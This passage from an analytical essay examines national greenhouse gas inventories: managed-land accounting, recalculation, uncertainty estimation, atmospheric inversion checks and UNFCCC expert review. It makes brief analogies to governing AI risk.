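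This is why compilers count everything on managed land as human-caused. Managed land is land where people have intervened for productive, ecological or social purposes. Each state decides which of its land qualifies. *The LULUCF Data Hub* (Melo, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), which covers land use, land-use change and forestry, gives the shares of forest that states treat as managed: 99 per cent in the European Union, 97 per cent in the United States, 82 per cent in Russia, 62 per cent in Canada and about half in Brazil. Brazil counts protected indigenous lands in the Amazon as managed.

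Global carbon models use a different boundary. The Global Carbon Project, an international research group, estimates land-use emissions with "bookkeeping models", which track the carbon that people release or store directly through activities such as clearing, logging, replanting and draining peat. The models leave out the extra plant growth caused by carbon dioxide and climate change, which the researchers estimate separately and count as part of the natural sink.

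Suppose a country clears some forest and releases 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. In the same year its remaining forest, all of it managed, absorbs 8 million tonnes because the air contains more carbon dioxide. The inventory would correctly show a net removal of 3 million tonnes, while a bookkeeping model would correctly show an emission of 5 million because it leaves out that absorption.

Globally, the two conventions give totals with opposite signs. Melo, Rossi and their co-authors, who include Giacomo Grassi of the European Commission's research centre, compared averages for 2001 to 2023. The inventories show the world's land removing 3.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, while the models show land use adding 4.7 billion. The gap of 8.1 billion tonnes is about a fifth of fossil emissions. An earlier paper led by Grassi put the gap at 7 billion tonnes, according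 to LMU's *Scientists highlight mismatch in land-use emissions estimates* (2025).

Melo and colleagues then translated the models' results into the inventories' terms. First they sorted all the figures into the same classes, such as standing forest, deforestation and organic soils. Then they used maps of managed forest to estimate how much of the models' "natural" uptake states would count as human-caused, and moved that amount into the human-caused total. The gap shrank to 1.8 billion tonnes, so more than three quarters of the original gap came from differences in definitions.

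They got a similar result with a model based on satellite images, which put the net uptake of all the world's forests at 5.8 billion tonnes a year. For managed forest alone, the figure was 3.5 billion, close to the 3.2 billion in the inventories.

These results mostly dispel the suspicion that states have simply invented huge carbon sinks, but they don't rule this out for individual countries. The remaining 1.8 billion tonnes is about twice what Japan emits from fossil fuels in a year. In 19 countries, the translated estimates from both the carbon models and the satellite model still differ from the inventory by more than 100 million tonnes a year. Emissions from deforestation are also stable or slightly falling in the inventories and the carbon models but rising in the satellite model. The researchers relied on states' own reports to decide which forest was managed, so the translation cannot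 show whether a state classified its forest reasonably.

The models are not a fixed standard either. For 2015 to 2024, Friedlingstein estimates land-use emissions at about 5.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, give or take 2.6 billion. This estimate is higher than the previous edition's, mainly because the project dropped the model with the lowest figures. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives the newest estimate, 4.9 billion tonnes a year for 2016 to 2025.

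In July 2024, the IPCC brought inventory experts, carbon modellers and satellite researchers together in Italy for a meeting on *Reconciling Anthropogenic Land Use Emissions*. According to Melo and colleagues, the participants broadly agreed that modellers should translate their results into the inventories' terms when they inform climate policy. They preferred the word "translate" to "reconcile" or "harmonize". The outline of the IPCC's next assessment report takes the same approach. The scientists are therefore adapting to the governments' convention, although the scientists' own convention separates human from natural causes more finely. Governments had already based their targets and reports on the managed-land rule, and for policy this mattered more than the finer separation.

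Managed land is a partial failure for premise 1. All states share one rule, but each decides how much of its territory the rule applies to. A state that declares more of its forest managed can claim the carbon those trees absorb, but must also report the emissions when they burn. Some states treat natural disturbances such as fires separately, and must say how they do so and whether the national total includes the figures. A careful reader can therefore find out why two forest figures differ, but cannot compare them simply by subtracting one from the other.

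### Recalculation

Switching to a better method partway through a series can create a false trend, as changing tiers would for the dairy cows. Under the rules, states must therefore recalculate the whole series with the new method, explain the change and describe its effect on the trend.

When compilers lack the data to apply a new method to 1990, they can adjust the old estimate using years for which they have estimates from both methods. Suppose a country has reported 2.0 million tonnes from its landfills for 1990 and 1.0 million for last year, and a new survey raises last year's figure to 1.2 million. If the survey also raises the figures for the other years it covers by 20 per cent, compilers raise the older figures by 20 per cent too. The 1990 figure becomes 2.4 million tonnes, and the fall since then is still 50 per cent. This works only if the relationship between the two methods was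 the same in 1990, so the guidelines also describe alternatives such as interpolating between known years or following a related statistic.

Recalculation can have political consequences, because many targets are percentages of base-year emissions. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year and must cut 5 per cent has a target of 95 million tonnes, so it misses the target if it now emits 97 million. If compilers then find another 3 million tonnes in the base year but none in the current year, the target rises to 97.85 million tonnes and the country meets it.

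According to the UNFCCC's account of the workshop, the experts in Bonn agreed that recalculations should improve accuracy, be fully transparent and face closer review. They also considered stricter measures, namely a time limit on recalculations, a ban on them for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and a check on whether a change helped the state meet its commitment, but reached no consensus on any of these.

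Pulles (2016), *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, compared successive submissions by Annex I Parties. Excluding land use, most revisions to estimates of 2008 emissions were no larger than 3 per cent, and increases were about as common as decreases. Estimates for the early years, including 1990, tended to rise, which would make percentage targets easier to meet, but at least part of the rise came from countries that had only recently begun to report. Revisions to land-use estimates were often very large.

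Base years also differ. Most developed countries use 1990, but several formerly communist countries chose earlier years. Poland and Bulgaria use 1988, and Hungary uses the average of 1985 to 1987. A 20 per cent cut "since the base year" therefore covers a different period in Hungary than in France.

### How the rules themselves change

Nine years passed between the IPCC's acceptance of the 2006 Guidelines and their compulsory use by Annex I Parties. The Parties adopted reporting rules based on the Guidelines in Warsaw in November 2013, for inventories due from 15 April 2015. States could still submit their tables late if the upgraded reporting software was late. For many developing countries, the 2006 Guidelines became compulsory only with the first reports under the Paris Agreement, due at the end of 2024.

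In the meantime, the Parties gave up some accuracy for comparability. As long as every state used the older methods, their figures remained comparable, even where science had moved on. Pulles warns scientists to use official inventories with care, because the figures may not reflect research that appeared after the Parties had settled the guidelines. A nine-year-old method is usually still serviceable for coal and cattle, but frontier AI systems can change substantially within one year, so a common method for AI risk would need to be revised much faster.

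Compilers have to read the 2019 Refinement together with the 2006 Guidelines, because it updates some parts, adds others and leaves the rest unchanged. IPCC (2019) lists these changes section by section. It also adds advice on keeping a time series consistent when the IPCC publishes new emission factors. Under the Paris rules, states must use any later version or refinement that the Parties agree on, but the 2019 Refinement remains optional until the Parties agree to adopt it.

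The IPCC is preparing two more methodology reports, one on short-lived climate forcers (pollutants such as soot that affect the climate but do not stay in the air for long) and one on technologies that capture carbon dioxide or remove it from the atmosphere. Its *Publications* page records meetings in 2024 to define the scope of both. The Paris reporting rules are also due for revision. C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026) says that the Parties must review them for the first time by 2028, drawing on what they have learned from the first rounds of reporting and expert review.

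## Accuracy: stated uncertainty and checks against the atmosphere

A country can follow every rule on methods, tables and units and still get its emissions wrong. The reporting rules require compilers to estimate the possible error, which they do from the uncertainty of their own inputs. Atmospheric scientists check emissions separately by measuring the gases in the air and calculating what emissions would have produced those levels.

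### How compilers calculate uncertainty

Compilers express uncertainty as a range that should have a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value. The IPCC defines percentage uncertainty as half the width of that range divided by the estimate. If a source emits 80 tonnes and the range runs from 64 to 96, the uncertainty is 20 per cent.

Some uncertainty ranges come from data. *Uncertainty analysis in National Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Ezcurra, 2025), a UNFCCC training course for developing countries, gives the example of a survey of 30 forest plots. The plots hold an average of 93.7 tonnes of carbon per hectare, with a standard deviation of 10.2, so the average is uncertain by about 4 per cent. For fuel sales, compilers can look at how much the energy ministry later revised its figures. If the ministry raised last year's diesel figure by nearly 5 per cent in the next edition, 5 per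 cent is a reasonable guess for the uncertainty.

Compilers often lack such data and rely instead on expert judgement or default ranges from the guidelines. According to Ezcurra, many developing countries have few staff with statistical training and receive data with no stated uncertainty.

To combine the uncertainties of the activity data and the emission factor, compilers use the rule for a product:

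U = √(U(A)² + U(F)²)

U(A) and U(F) are the percentage uncertainties of the activity data and the factor. Suppose the count of the one million dairy cows is uncertain by 5 per cent and the factor by 30 per cent. The methane estimate is then uncertain by √(5² + 30²), or 30.4 per cent. A perfect count of the cows would reduce this only to 30 per cent, so the compilers should spend their money on improving the factor.

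For a total, they use the rule for a sum:

U(total) = √(Σᵢ (U(i) × E(i))²) / |Σᵢ E(i)|

Here E(i) is the estimate for source i and U(i) its uncertainty. One of Ezcurra's examples has five sources that emit 200, 500, 300, 100 and 800 tonnes, with uncertainties of 40, 30, 10, 80 and 20 per cent. The total of 1,900 tonnes is uncertain by only 13 per cent, because errors in different directions partly cancel. Subtraction can make the percentage uncertainty larger. If a country's land emits 500 tonnes, give or take 30 per cent, and absorbs 400, give or take 20 per cent, the net emission is 100 tonnes with an uncertainty of 170 per cent, so the compilers could not tell whether the land was a source or a sink.

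Both rules assume that the errors are fairly small and unrelated. If several sources depend on the same doubtful factor, their errors go in the same direction and the sum rule understates the uncertainty. Compilers can then use a Monte Carlo simulation. They give each input a probability distribution, and a computer draws a value from each, calculates the emissions and repeats this thousands of times. The uncertainty range is the middle 95 per cent of the results. Defra's *Treatment of Uncertainties for National Estimates of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, a British government report, describes the ability to handle related errors as a major advantage of such methods.

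The IPCC describes a simulation of carbon in American farm soils that drew on about 75 published studies and land records from more than 400,000 points. From 50,000 runs, the researchers estimated that mineral soils gained an average of 10.7 million tonnes of carbon a year between 1982 and 1997, with a range of 6.5 to 15.2 million. The coefficients for how farming practices change the soil accounted for 90 per cent of the uncertainty.

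Simulation also works with lopsided ranges, which can matter a lot. In another of Ezcurra's examples, one source emits 3.2 tonnes of a 157-tonne total, but its factor could be anywhere from zero to ten times the assumed value. Mainly because of that source, the total could be 22 per cent too low but only 7 per cent too high.

These calculations deal mainly with random errors and mostly miss bias, which makes an estimate consistently too high or too low. In one exercise in the course, the July figure for gas burned in power stations has lost a digit, so the annual total is about 17 per cent too low. Compilers can find the mistake by comparing July's gas with the electricity generated, because the plants appear to have turned 363 per cent of the fuel's energy into power. Combining the uncertainties, by any formula, would not have revealed the error. The uncertainty range also doesn't account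 for sources that compilers have forgotten.

### Why a trend can be more certain than a level

Suppose a country's emissions from one source fall from 100 to 80 million tonnes, and compilers use the same emission factor in both years. The factor is uncertain by 20 per cent. If the true factor is 20 per cent higher, emissions really fell from 120 to 96 million tonnes, which is still a fall of 20 per cent. The factor cancels in the ratio of the two years:

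E(2) / E(1) = (A(2) × F) / (A(1) × F) = A(2) / A(1)

Errors in the activity data remain. If these are 3 per cent in each year and independent between years, the ratio of the two years' emissions is uncertain by √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 per cent. The ratio is 80 per cent, and 4.2 per cent of 80 is 3.4. The country therefore knows that its emissions fell by 20 per cent, give or take 3.4 percentage points, even though it knows the level in either year only to within about 20 per cent.

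The errors cancel only if they are the same in both years. In a Monte Carlo simulation, compilers represent this by using the same random draw of the factor for both years. If they instead estimated a separate factor for each year, each with its own 20 per cent error, the fall would be 20 per cent give or take 23 points, and emissions might have risen. The errors also fail to cancel when a fixed factor misses an improvement, as with the repaired oil wells. If repairs cut emissions per unit of activity by 10 per cent, the real fall would be 28 per cent, well outside the calculated range.

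When a country's total emissions are compared between years, the errors cancel only in part, because sources with different errors grow and shrink at different rates. Ezcurra works through an inventory whose total falls from 314 to 203 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The uncertainty is 5.9 per cent for the latest total and 3.4 percentage points for the 36 per cent fall.

The IPCC's *Good Practice Guidance and Uncertainty Management in National Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (2000) put the uncertainty of a developed country's total in a single year at around 20 per cent, and that of the trend at a few per cent. Both figures came from an analysis of Britain's inventory that experts discussed in Paris in 1998. For later reports by Annex I Parties, Pulles gives 3 to 8 per cent for national totals. The later figures may be lower because compilers assumed narrower ranges for their inputs,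 so the difference does not show that inventories became several times more accurate.

The IPCC attributed most of the 20 per cent to gases other than carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide from fuel is easier to estimate because the carbon content of fuel varies little and, as Ezcurra notes, prices and taxes give people good reasons to count fuel accurately. But other gases do not always account for most of the uncertainty. In the 203-million-tonne inventory, methane and nitrous oxide make up about 20 per cent of the net total and contribute 23 per cent of the variance (the squared uncertainty that the sum rule adds up). Carbon uptake by forests, at less than 8 million tonnes, contributes 37 per cent, which is more than the 96 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from power stations and other energy industries contribute.

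These ranges have little legal effect. Pulles points out that a country either met its Kyoto target or did not, whatever the uncertainty. Reviewers did, however, use the ranges to choose cautious values when they replaced a deficient estimate. A trend uncertainty of a few per cent is uncomfortably close to the average Kyoto cut of 5 per cent.

### Following the rules and being right

*Are national greenhouse gas emissions reports scientifically valid?* (Swart, Bergamaschi and colleagues, 2007) responded to accusations that countries were misreporting emissions for their own benefit. It argued that the agreed procedures leave little room for this and let new science into the inventories step by step. Pulles, a co-author, later summarised the distinction behind this argument: an inventory may be good enough for the treaties even if scientists could challenge its figures. Reviewers check an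 inventory against the agreed methods, not against independent measurements.

India, for example, calculated its livestock methane emissions with tier 1 factors from the 2006 Guidelines. *Global greenhouse gas reconciliation 2022* (Deng, Ciais and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that the methods in the 2019 Refinement give 48 to 60 per cent higher livestock emissions for 2010. Since the Refinement is optional, using the older factors did not in itself break a rule.

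Checking an inventory against another database may not help, because both may rest on the same fuel statistics and default factors. EDGAR, a widely used emissions database, draws on national reports and IPCC factors. A real test needs evidence from outside the compilers' data. Researchers can get it for emissions by measuring gases in the air, but a forecast catastrophe has not happened yet, so there is nothing to measure.

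### Calculating backwards from the air

Scientists use inverse modelling to estimate emissions from measurements of the air. They begin with a prior, a map of the emissions they expect from each place. A transport model uses winds to calculate what concentrations those emissions would produce at each measuring station or along a satellite's path. The scientists compare the calculated concentrations with the measured ones, adjust the map until they agree better, and add up the emissions inside each country's borders.

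How far they adjust the map depends on how much they trust the prior and the measurements. For a single number, the usual rule is:

Best estimate = (P / s(P)² + M / s(M)²) / (1 / s(P)² + 1 / s(M)²)

P is the prior, M is the estimate from the measurements alone, and s(P) and s(M) are their standard errors. Suppose P is 10 million tonnes and M is 16 million. If both have a standard error of 5 million, the best estimate is 13 million. If there are few stations, and the standard error of M is therefore 15 million, the best estimate is only 10.6 million. An inversion result close to the inventory may therefore mean that the inventory is right, or that few measurements were taken in the area.

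Real inversions do this for many places at once. *National quantifications of methane emissions from fuel exploitation using high resolution inversions* describes one that covers regions with 96 per cent of the world's methane emissions from producing oil, gas and coal. The researchers took national reports as their prior, then adjusted emissions in cells about 50 km across using data from the satellite instrument TROPOMI for May 2018 to February 2020. Iraq and Libya had not reported since 2000, so their priors came from tier 1 methods.

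### Methane: the strongest test

Deng and colleagues compared national inventories with 22 global inversions: nine for carbon dioxide, nine for methane and four for nitrous oxide. For each gas they chose 12 countries or groups of countries, mostly large emitters that cover enough area for the models to resolve. Some methane inversions used measurements from ground stations, while others used measurements from the Japanese satellite GOSAT.

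These are some of their results for methane, in millions of tonnes a year:

| Country or group | Sources | Inventory | Ground-station inversions | Satellite inversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2010–2015 | All human-caused | 54 | 58 | 48 |
| Mexico, 2010–2020 | All human-caused | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Brazil, 2010–2020 | All human-caused | 17 | 21 | 24 |
| Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan, 2010s | Fossil fuels | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |

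For India and Pakistan, the inversions gave totals more than 50 per cent above the inventories. The largest gap was in the Gulf, where methane from fossil fuels in the 2010s was about nine times the reported amount according to the ground-station inversions and eight times according to the satellite ones. These figures are for Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Qatar combined.

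Deng and colleagues suspect that part of the Gulf gap comes from "ultra-emitters", leaks from wells, compressors and other equipment that release more than 20 tonnes of methane an hour but usually last less than a day. Most countries leave these leaks out of their inventories because they are random and hard to quantify. Old reports may also explain some of the gap. Oman had reported only for 1994 and Iraq only for 1997, so the researchers had to fill in the missing years. Still, no plausible error in the inversions would eliminate an eightfold gap. The Gulf has no ground stations, but its clear skies give the satellite an unusually good view.

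Inventories can also be too high. Venezuela's figure for methane from fossil fuels in 2010 was about four times the satellite estimate. The researchers have no clear explanation, but sanctions later cut the country's oil production steeply, and its inventory may not reflect this.

China's reported methane total seems to match atmospheric estimates, but its figures for individual sources may not. *Observed changes in China's methane emissions linked to policy drivers* reports a similar match for the total, with 50 million tonnes a year from an inversion for 2010 to 2017 against 54 million in the official report for 2014. In the ground-station inversions that Deng and colleagues used, however, fossil-fuel methane was 24 per cent below the inventory and methane from farming and waste was well above it. Offsetting errors can make a total look right, and a government that relied on such an inventory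 might cut the wrong source.

### How much depends on the starting point

The ground-station and satellite inversions usually differed from the inventory in the same direction, which is reassuring because the two sets of measurements are independent. But most of the inversions started from the same prior estimate, based on EDGAR. Deng and colleagues therefore repeated the methane comparison using another database, GAINS, for fossil-fuel emissions. The results were similar in most countries, but in Russia the satellite estimate rose by 45 per cent and the ground-station estimate by 75 per cent.

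The American results are more troubling because the trend depended on the prior. With the EDGAR prior, the inversions showed roughly steady methane emissions since 2000, while the inventory showed a slow decline. With the GAINS prior, they showed emissions growing by 24 per cent between 2010 and 2020. Deng and colleagues argue that inversions should estimate trends better than levels because most of their bias stays the same from year to year. Compilers reason the same way about a shared emission factor, but this reasoning did not hold for the inversions in the United States.

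North America also has plenty of data. *Observation-derived 2010-2019 trends in methane emissions and intensities* used 47 ground sites there and more than 240,000 satellite readings. Most tropical countries have few ground stations or none, and clouds block the satellite's view. For Indonesia, the inversions show human-caused methane emissions dropping by 15 to 25 per cent in single years. Drops that large are hard to believe for any source except perhaps flooded rice fields.

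The models also have trouble separating sources that lie close together. Wetlands and gas fields both emit methane on Russia's Yamal Peninsula, and the models can attribute Turkmenistan's emissions to Kazakhstan because it is downwind. Finer grids help. Cazorla, Dawidowski and colleagues estimated South American methane emissions from 2021 satellite data at a resolution of up to 25 km.

For nitrous oxide, the inversions are less stable than the inventories they are meant to test. An earlier set of inversions put American emissions 42 per cent below the inventory, and the newer set puts them 4 per cent below. Deng and colleagues conclude that the inversions disagree too much to prove most nitrous oxide inventories wrong. But they think many tropical countries report too little, partly because the IPCC's default emission factors come mostly from measurements in temperate climates.

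### Why carbon dioxide is harder to check

The inversions hardly test the largest item in most inventories, carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Plants and soils exchange so much carbon with the air that errors in reported fuel emissions are hard to see. *Low latency global carbon budget reveals strong land sink recovery in 2025* (2026) estimates that the world's land released a net 3.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 and absorbed a net 7.5 billion in 2025, a change of about 11 billion tonnes. Fossil emissions are about 38 billion tonnes a year, so if every country understated its own by 5 per cent, the missing amount would be only about 2 billion tonnes.

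Researchers therefore usually treat fossil emissions as known and use the measurements to estimate how much carbon the land absorbs. Deng and colleagues subtracted the same fossil emissions from every inversion, taking the figures for Annex I countries from the inventories. *Designing a statistical procedure for monitoring global carbon dioxide emissions* (2019) explains that if a country understates its fossil emissions, the air contains more carbon dioxide than the reported figure implies, and such a method lowers its estimate of the land sink until the budget balances, so the misreporting is mistaken for weaker absorption by the land.

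That leaves the land-use sector, which can be tested only after researchers have allowed for the managed-land gap. For the European Union, the ground-station inversions agree closely with the inventory. For Russia, they show managed land absorbing about 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year between 2011 and 2020, against 0.7 billion in the inventory. For Canada, they show a sink of nearly 500 million tonnes a year, while the inventory shows managed land absorbing about as much as it emits. Part of that difference may arise because Canada's inventory excludes forest fires as natural, along with the regrowth that follows them.

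These comparisons offer some support for premises 1 and 2. Inventories and inversions generally agree better for the United States and the European Union, which have reported every year and gone through regular expert review, than for the Gulf states or India. But rich countries also have better statistics and more measuring stations, and the default factors suit their climates, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much of the better agreement is due to review. Confidence in the inventories for fossil carbon dioxide still rests mainly on fuel records.

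The IPCC encourages states to compare their inventories with atmospheric data but does not require it. Switzerland, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Australia are among the few that include inversions in their reports. Deng and colleagues want more states to do so, and recommend measurement campaigns in oil, gas and coal regions to improve emission factors. They also ask states to publish maps of their managed land, so that researchers can check that inventories and inversions cover the same forests.

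## Expert review: what the teams check and what their work changed

In a review, experts from other countries read a state's inventory, question the people who compiled it and publish a list of things to improve. According to premise 2, this helped make the figures comparable. Comparisons with atmospheric measurements could not separate the effect of review from that of good statistics. A more direct test is to look at what reviewers check and how much the figures changed during review.

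### One inventory's path through review

Annex I Parties submit an inventory by 15 April each year, and its latest figures are for two years earlier. Slovakia submitted its tables on 13 April 2022 and the accompanying report a day later. Staff of the UNFCCC secretariat, the treaty's permanent office in Bonn, examine each submission first. They check that it is complete, on time and in the right format, then compare its figures with those of other countries and other years.

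UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2023) describes the review software. One tool displays every Annex I Party's activity data, notation keys and implied emission factors (reported emissions divided by activity data), and another picks out statistical outliers. If a country reported 60,000 tonnes of methane from one million dairy cows, its implied factor would be 60 kg per cow, about half the Western European default. That could be a mistake, or the cows could be small and eat little. The staff can't tell which from the tables alone, so they note such problems in an assessment report, which only the state and its review team receive.

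Another check compares two estimates within a single inventory. Compilers calculate carbon dioxide emissions from fuel once from the country's total fuel supply and again by adding up emissions from the sectors that burn it. In 2023 the experts who lead the reviews suggested flagging any gap of more than 5 per cent between the two.

The expert team then begins its review. *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process* (Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual schedule. About four weeks before the main review week, the team sends the state preliminary questions, and the state has two weeks to answer. The experts ask more questions during the review week and tell the state their findings at the end. About two months later, they send the state a draft report. The state has a month to comment, and the team has another month to consider the comments and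 finish the report, which the secretariat then publishes.

Slovakia's review week began on 26 September 2022, and the secretariat published the report on 4 April 2023, nine days before Slovakia submitted its next inventory. The compilers should have known the main findings since the autumn, but the final version came too late to help them much. The report on Slovakia's 2021 review took even longer. UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2022) shows that it was still unpublished on the day the 2022 review began.

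### The reviewers

A team consists of a generalist and experts on five sectors: energy, industry, agriculture, land use and waste. The generalist covers matters that affect the whole inventory, such as the uncertainty analysis. Two members also act as lead reviewers, who manage the team and its dealings with the state. A secretariat staff member supports them as review officer. The team examines both the figures and the national system, meaning the institutions, staff and procedures that produce the inventory.

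Governments nominate experts to the roster, but the experts must take a course and pass examinations before they can review. In 2023, 43 people took the taught course, 20 sat the examinations and 13 qualified.

According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, reviewers should not be nationals of the state under review, and that state should not have nominated or funded them. The secretariat also tries to balance experts from developed and developing countries. UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* (2026) shows that the team that reviewed Czechia's first report under the Paris Agreement came from Japan, Luxembourg, Serbia, Belarus, Nigeria, Panama, South Africa and Ireland. Luxembourg and Ireland share a joint EU climate target with Czechia, so the nationality rule doesn't exclude everyone with an interest in the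 result.

Different teams can read the same guidelines differently, so reviews could themselves introduce inconsistency. Hanle and colleagues describe a remedy that began with land use. A team unsure how to interpret the guidelines can ask an advisory committee without naming the state under review. The members each give their view, and the team decides for itself. Even so, three years after Annex I Parties began to use the threshold for skipping insignificant sources, teams were still applying it inconsistently.

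### Desk, centralised and in-country reviews

The same kind of team can work in three ways:

| | Desk review | Centralised review | In-country review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where experts work | Their usual workplaces | Together in one place, usually Bonn | In the state under review |
| States per team | Usually 2 | Usually 3, formerly up to 7 | 1 |
| Experts per team | About 12 | 15–17 | 6 |
| Main advantage | No travel costs | Experts concentrate on the review and share the work | Close contact with the state's compilers |
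| Main drawback | Other work distracts the experts | Less time with each state's compilers | The most work per state |

Hanle and colleagues report that the secretariat has trouble finding people to do desk reviews, even though these seem an obvious way to save money. Experts working at home still have their ordinary jobs to do, and they get no daily allowance. In-country reviews are the most popular with experts and also teach more people in the host country how a review works.

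Under the Paris Agreement, a state's first report requires an in-country review, although developing countries may choose a centralised one. In years when an Annex I Party submits only an inventory, the secretariat does a simplified review without an expert team.

### What a Paris review may judge

A review team under the Paris Agreement checks whether a state's report follows the reporting rules. It also considers the state's progress towards its climate target and any support it has given to developing countries, and it identifies areas for improvement. It may not make political judgements, assess whether the target, policies or support are adequate, or question whether the state's chosen indicators are good measures of progress.

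Slovakia's review took place in Bratislava in March 2025. UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* (2025) lists 19 findings on the inventory. Each describes a problem, gives Slovakia's explanation and ends with a "recommendation" if the rule in question is mandatory or an "encouragement" if it is not.

For example, Slovakia had used tier 1 to estimate methane from coal and other solid fuels burned in homes, even though these emissions belong to a key category. The compilers explained that they had carried out three large surveys of household heating but still lacked suitable emission factors. The rules do not require tier 2, so the team could only encourage the compilers to move to it. The team also recommended that they document why they had not yet done so.

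The reviewers also found plain mistakes. Slovakia's report gave a 12 per cent fall in emissions from industry between 2021 and 2022, while the tables implied 18 per cent. Slovakia thought the error arose because converting the document to a PDF had shifted a column of figures by nine years. In the cattle data, the milk yield of non-dairy cows dropped from 6.46 kg a day for 1990–2020 to 4.63 kg for 2021–2022. The compilers had copied the figures from the statistical office and did not know why they had changed. The drop would create a false trend if the office had only changed its method, so the team asked the compilers to find out the reason.

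Other findings were trivial. Slovakia had entered "not occurring" for fuel burned by fishing boats. The reviewers pointed to UN statistics showing that the country produced 4,119 tonnes of fish in 2021, over half of it from fish farms. Slovakia replied that it had no registered fishing vessels and no law that allowed commercial fishing. The reviewers still recommended that Slovakia confirm whether any such activity took place.

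Under the Kyoto Protocol, reviewers could replace a country's figures, but none of the 19 findings on Slovakia did so. The team also found nothing to improve in Slovakia's description of its target, the joint EU cut of at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. This meant only that Slovakia had described the target properly, because the team's remit did not include judging whether 55 per cent was enough.

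Governments can ask one another broader questions about their reports at a later stage. In UNFCCC's *Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2025), Britain asks Slovakia a question about energy that refers to the closure of the coal power station at Nováky.

### Pulles's test of the reviews

Pulles, who had served as a lead reviewer, wanted to know whether the improvement in inventories justified the effort. To measure the effort, he invited about 200 reviewers and secretariat staff to take an online survey in early 2016, and 46 replied. About 70 per cent of them came from Annex I Parties and a little under 20 per cent from developing countries.

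From their answers, he estimated that an in-country review took about 150 working days and a centralised review about 83 days per state, counting experts and secretariat staff but not the state's own compilers. There were 40 to 44 reviews a year between 2009 and 2014, and about a fifth were in-country. For 40 reviews, that gives:

40 × (0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 83) ≈ 3,900 working days

Pulles rounds the yearly total to 4,000 days of work, equivalent to about 18 people working full time. Secretariat staff do about a quarter of it. The figure is rough because it is based on few replies, from people estimating their own workload.

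To measure the improvement, he compared the inventories that Annex I Parties submitted in 2007 and from 2010 to 2014. He looked most closely at emissions in 2008, because each Party had estimated them five times. For each Party, he calculated the standard deviation of the five estimates as a percentage of the national total. If a Party's five estimates were 100, 101, 99, 100 and 102 million tonnes, the standard deviation would be about 1 per cent.

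Without land use, the estimates for 2008 varied by no more than the uncertainty the Parties reported. Estimates for single sectors varied two to three times as much as totals. Pulles expected this, because random changes in different sectors partly cancel and because moving a source from one sector to another changes both sectors but not the total. The revisions also had no clear direction, so he concluded that nobody could show that the later estimates were closer to the truth than the earlier ones.

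Land use was very different. For the same year, 2008, Australia, Austria, Denmark, Germany and Switzerland each reported land use as a source of emissions in some submissions and as a sink in others. Review teams had accepted these swings year after year. Pulles blamed the IPCC's guidance, which he thought was either underdeveloped or open to too many interpretations, and doubted whether reviewing the sector made technical sense. He thought that if the swings reflected real scientific uncertainty, it would probably be wise to leave land use out of the reports.

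### What the small changes mean

Pulles compares the reviews to using "a sledgehammer to crack a nut". His data support a narrower claim, that after 2007 reviews did little to change national totals directly. He assumed, in the reviews' favour, that recalculations were largely a response to review by the state itself or by the UNFCCC's teams, although many result from new data.

But small changes don't show that reviews were useless. Compilers who know that foreign experts will check their tables have a reason to correct mistakes and resist political pressure before they submit. If this deterrent worked perfectly, reviewers would find nothing to correct and the figures would not change. The figures would also not change if reviewers were useless and the compilers were honest and careful anyway. Pulles's study can't distinguish these possibilities because it has no comparison group of similar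 states that did not expect a review.

Pulles also left out submissions from before 2007 because the review process was still developing, although reviews of individual inventories had begun in 2000. If reviewers made their biggest corrections in those early years, the study missed them.

His argument about uncertainty is less convincing. When compilers replace one plausible emission factor with another, it may well be impossible to tell which is closer to the truth. But adding a forgotten source or correcting a wrong digit improves the estimate, even if the change is far smaller than the uncertainty range. Reviewers can also make two countries' figures more comparable by getting a source moved to the right category, even though this doesn't change the national total.

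The secretariat's tight budget has kept it from reviewing every inventory each year, which creates something closer to a comparison group. It reviewed 22 of 43 inventories in 2021, 38 in 2022 and 10 in 2023. Researchers could compare how much reviewed and unreviewed states revised their figures, and how many mistakes they made. The comparison would be imperfect because six of the ten inventories reviewed in 2023 came from states that the secretariat had skipped the year before, and a state that isn't reviewed one year still expects a review later.

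Pulles does not think the effort was wasted. He credits the reviews with deterring cheating, giving governments confidence in each other's data, and making inventories more transparent, consistent, comparable, complete and accurate, as the treaty uses those terms. His evidence that inventories improved is weak. He notes that the reports accompanying the tables kept getting longer, but a longer report isn't necessarily better. He offers no measurement of deterrence.

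Three years later he co-authored the paper by Hanle and colleagues, which credits reviews with "material improvements" in the quality of what states report. This is compatible with his earlier finding, because reporting can improve while totals barely change. The paper adds that reviewers apply at home what they learn from other countries' inventories. A study of how each state's figures changed after its own review would not capture this benefit. However, the paper is the testimony of experienced reviewers, who may overrate their own work.

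### Ignoring small issues

To save effort, Pulles proposed that reviewers ignore any issue that would change the national total, or the total for a main sector, by less than a half or a third of its uncertainty range. This would apply only if a review team had already found the state's national system sound and the inventory generally met the treaty's quality criteria. He excluded land use.

Hanle and colleagues observe that experts often feel obliged to document every problem, however small, and want teams to have discretion to let immaterial ones go. The Slovak findings show the appeal of this idea, since Slovakia's fishing boats don't affect anyone's view of its emissions.

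But Pulles's threshold seems much too high. For a country that emits 100 million tonnes, give or take 5 per cent, the threshold would be half the uncertainty, or 2.5 million tonnes. That is 50 times the limit below which the country may leave out a source as insignificant. Three ignored errors of 1.5 million tonnes in the same direction would add up to 4.5 million, nearly as much as the average Kyoto cut. The rule would also give more leeway to states with more uncertain inventories, and a state that wanted to cheat would know how much it could hide.

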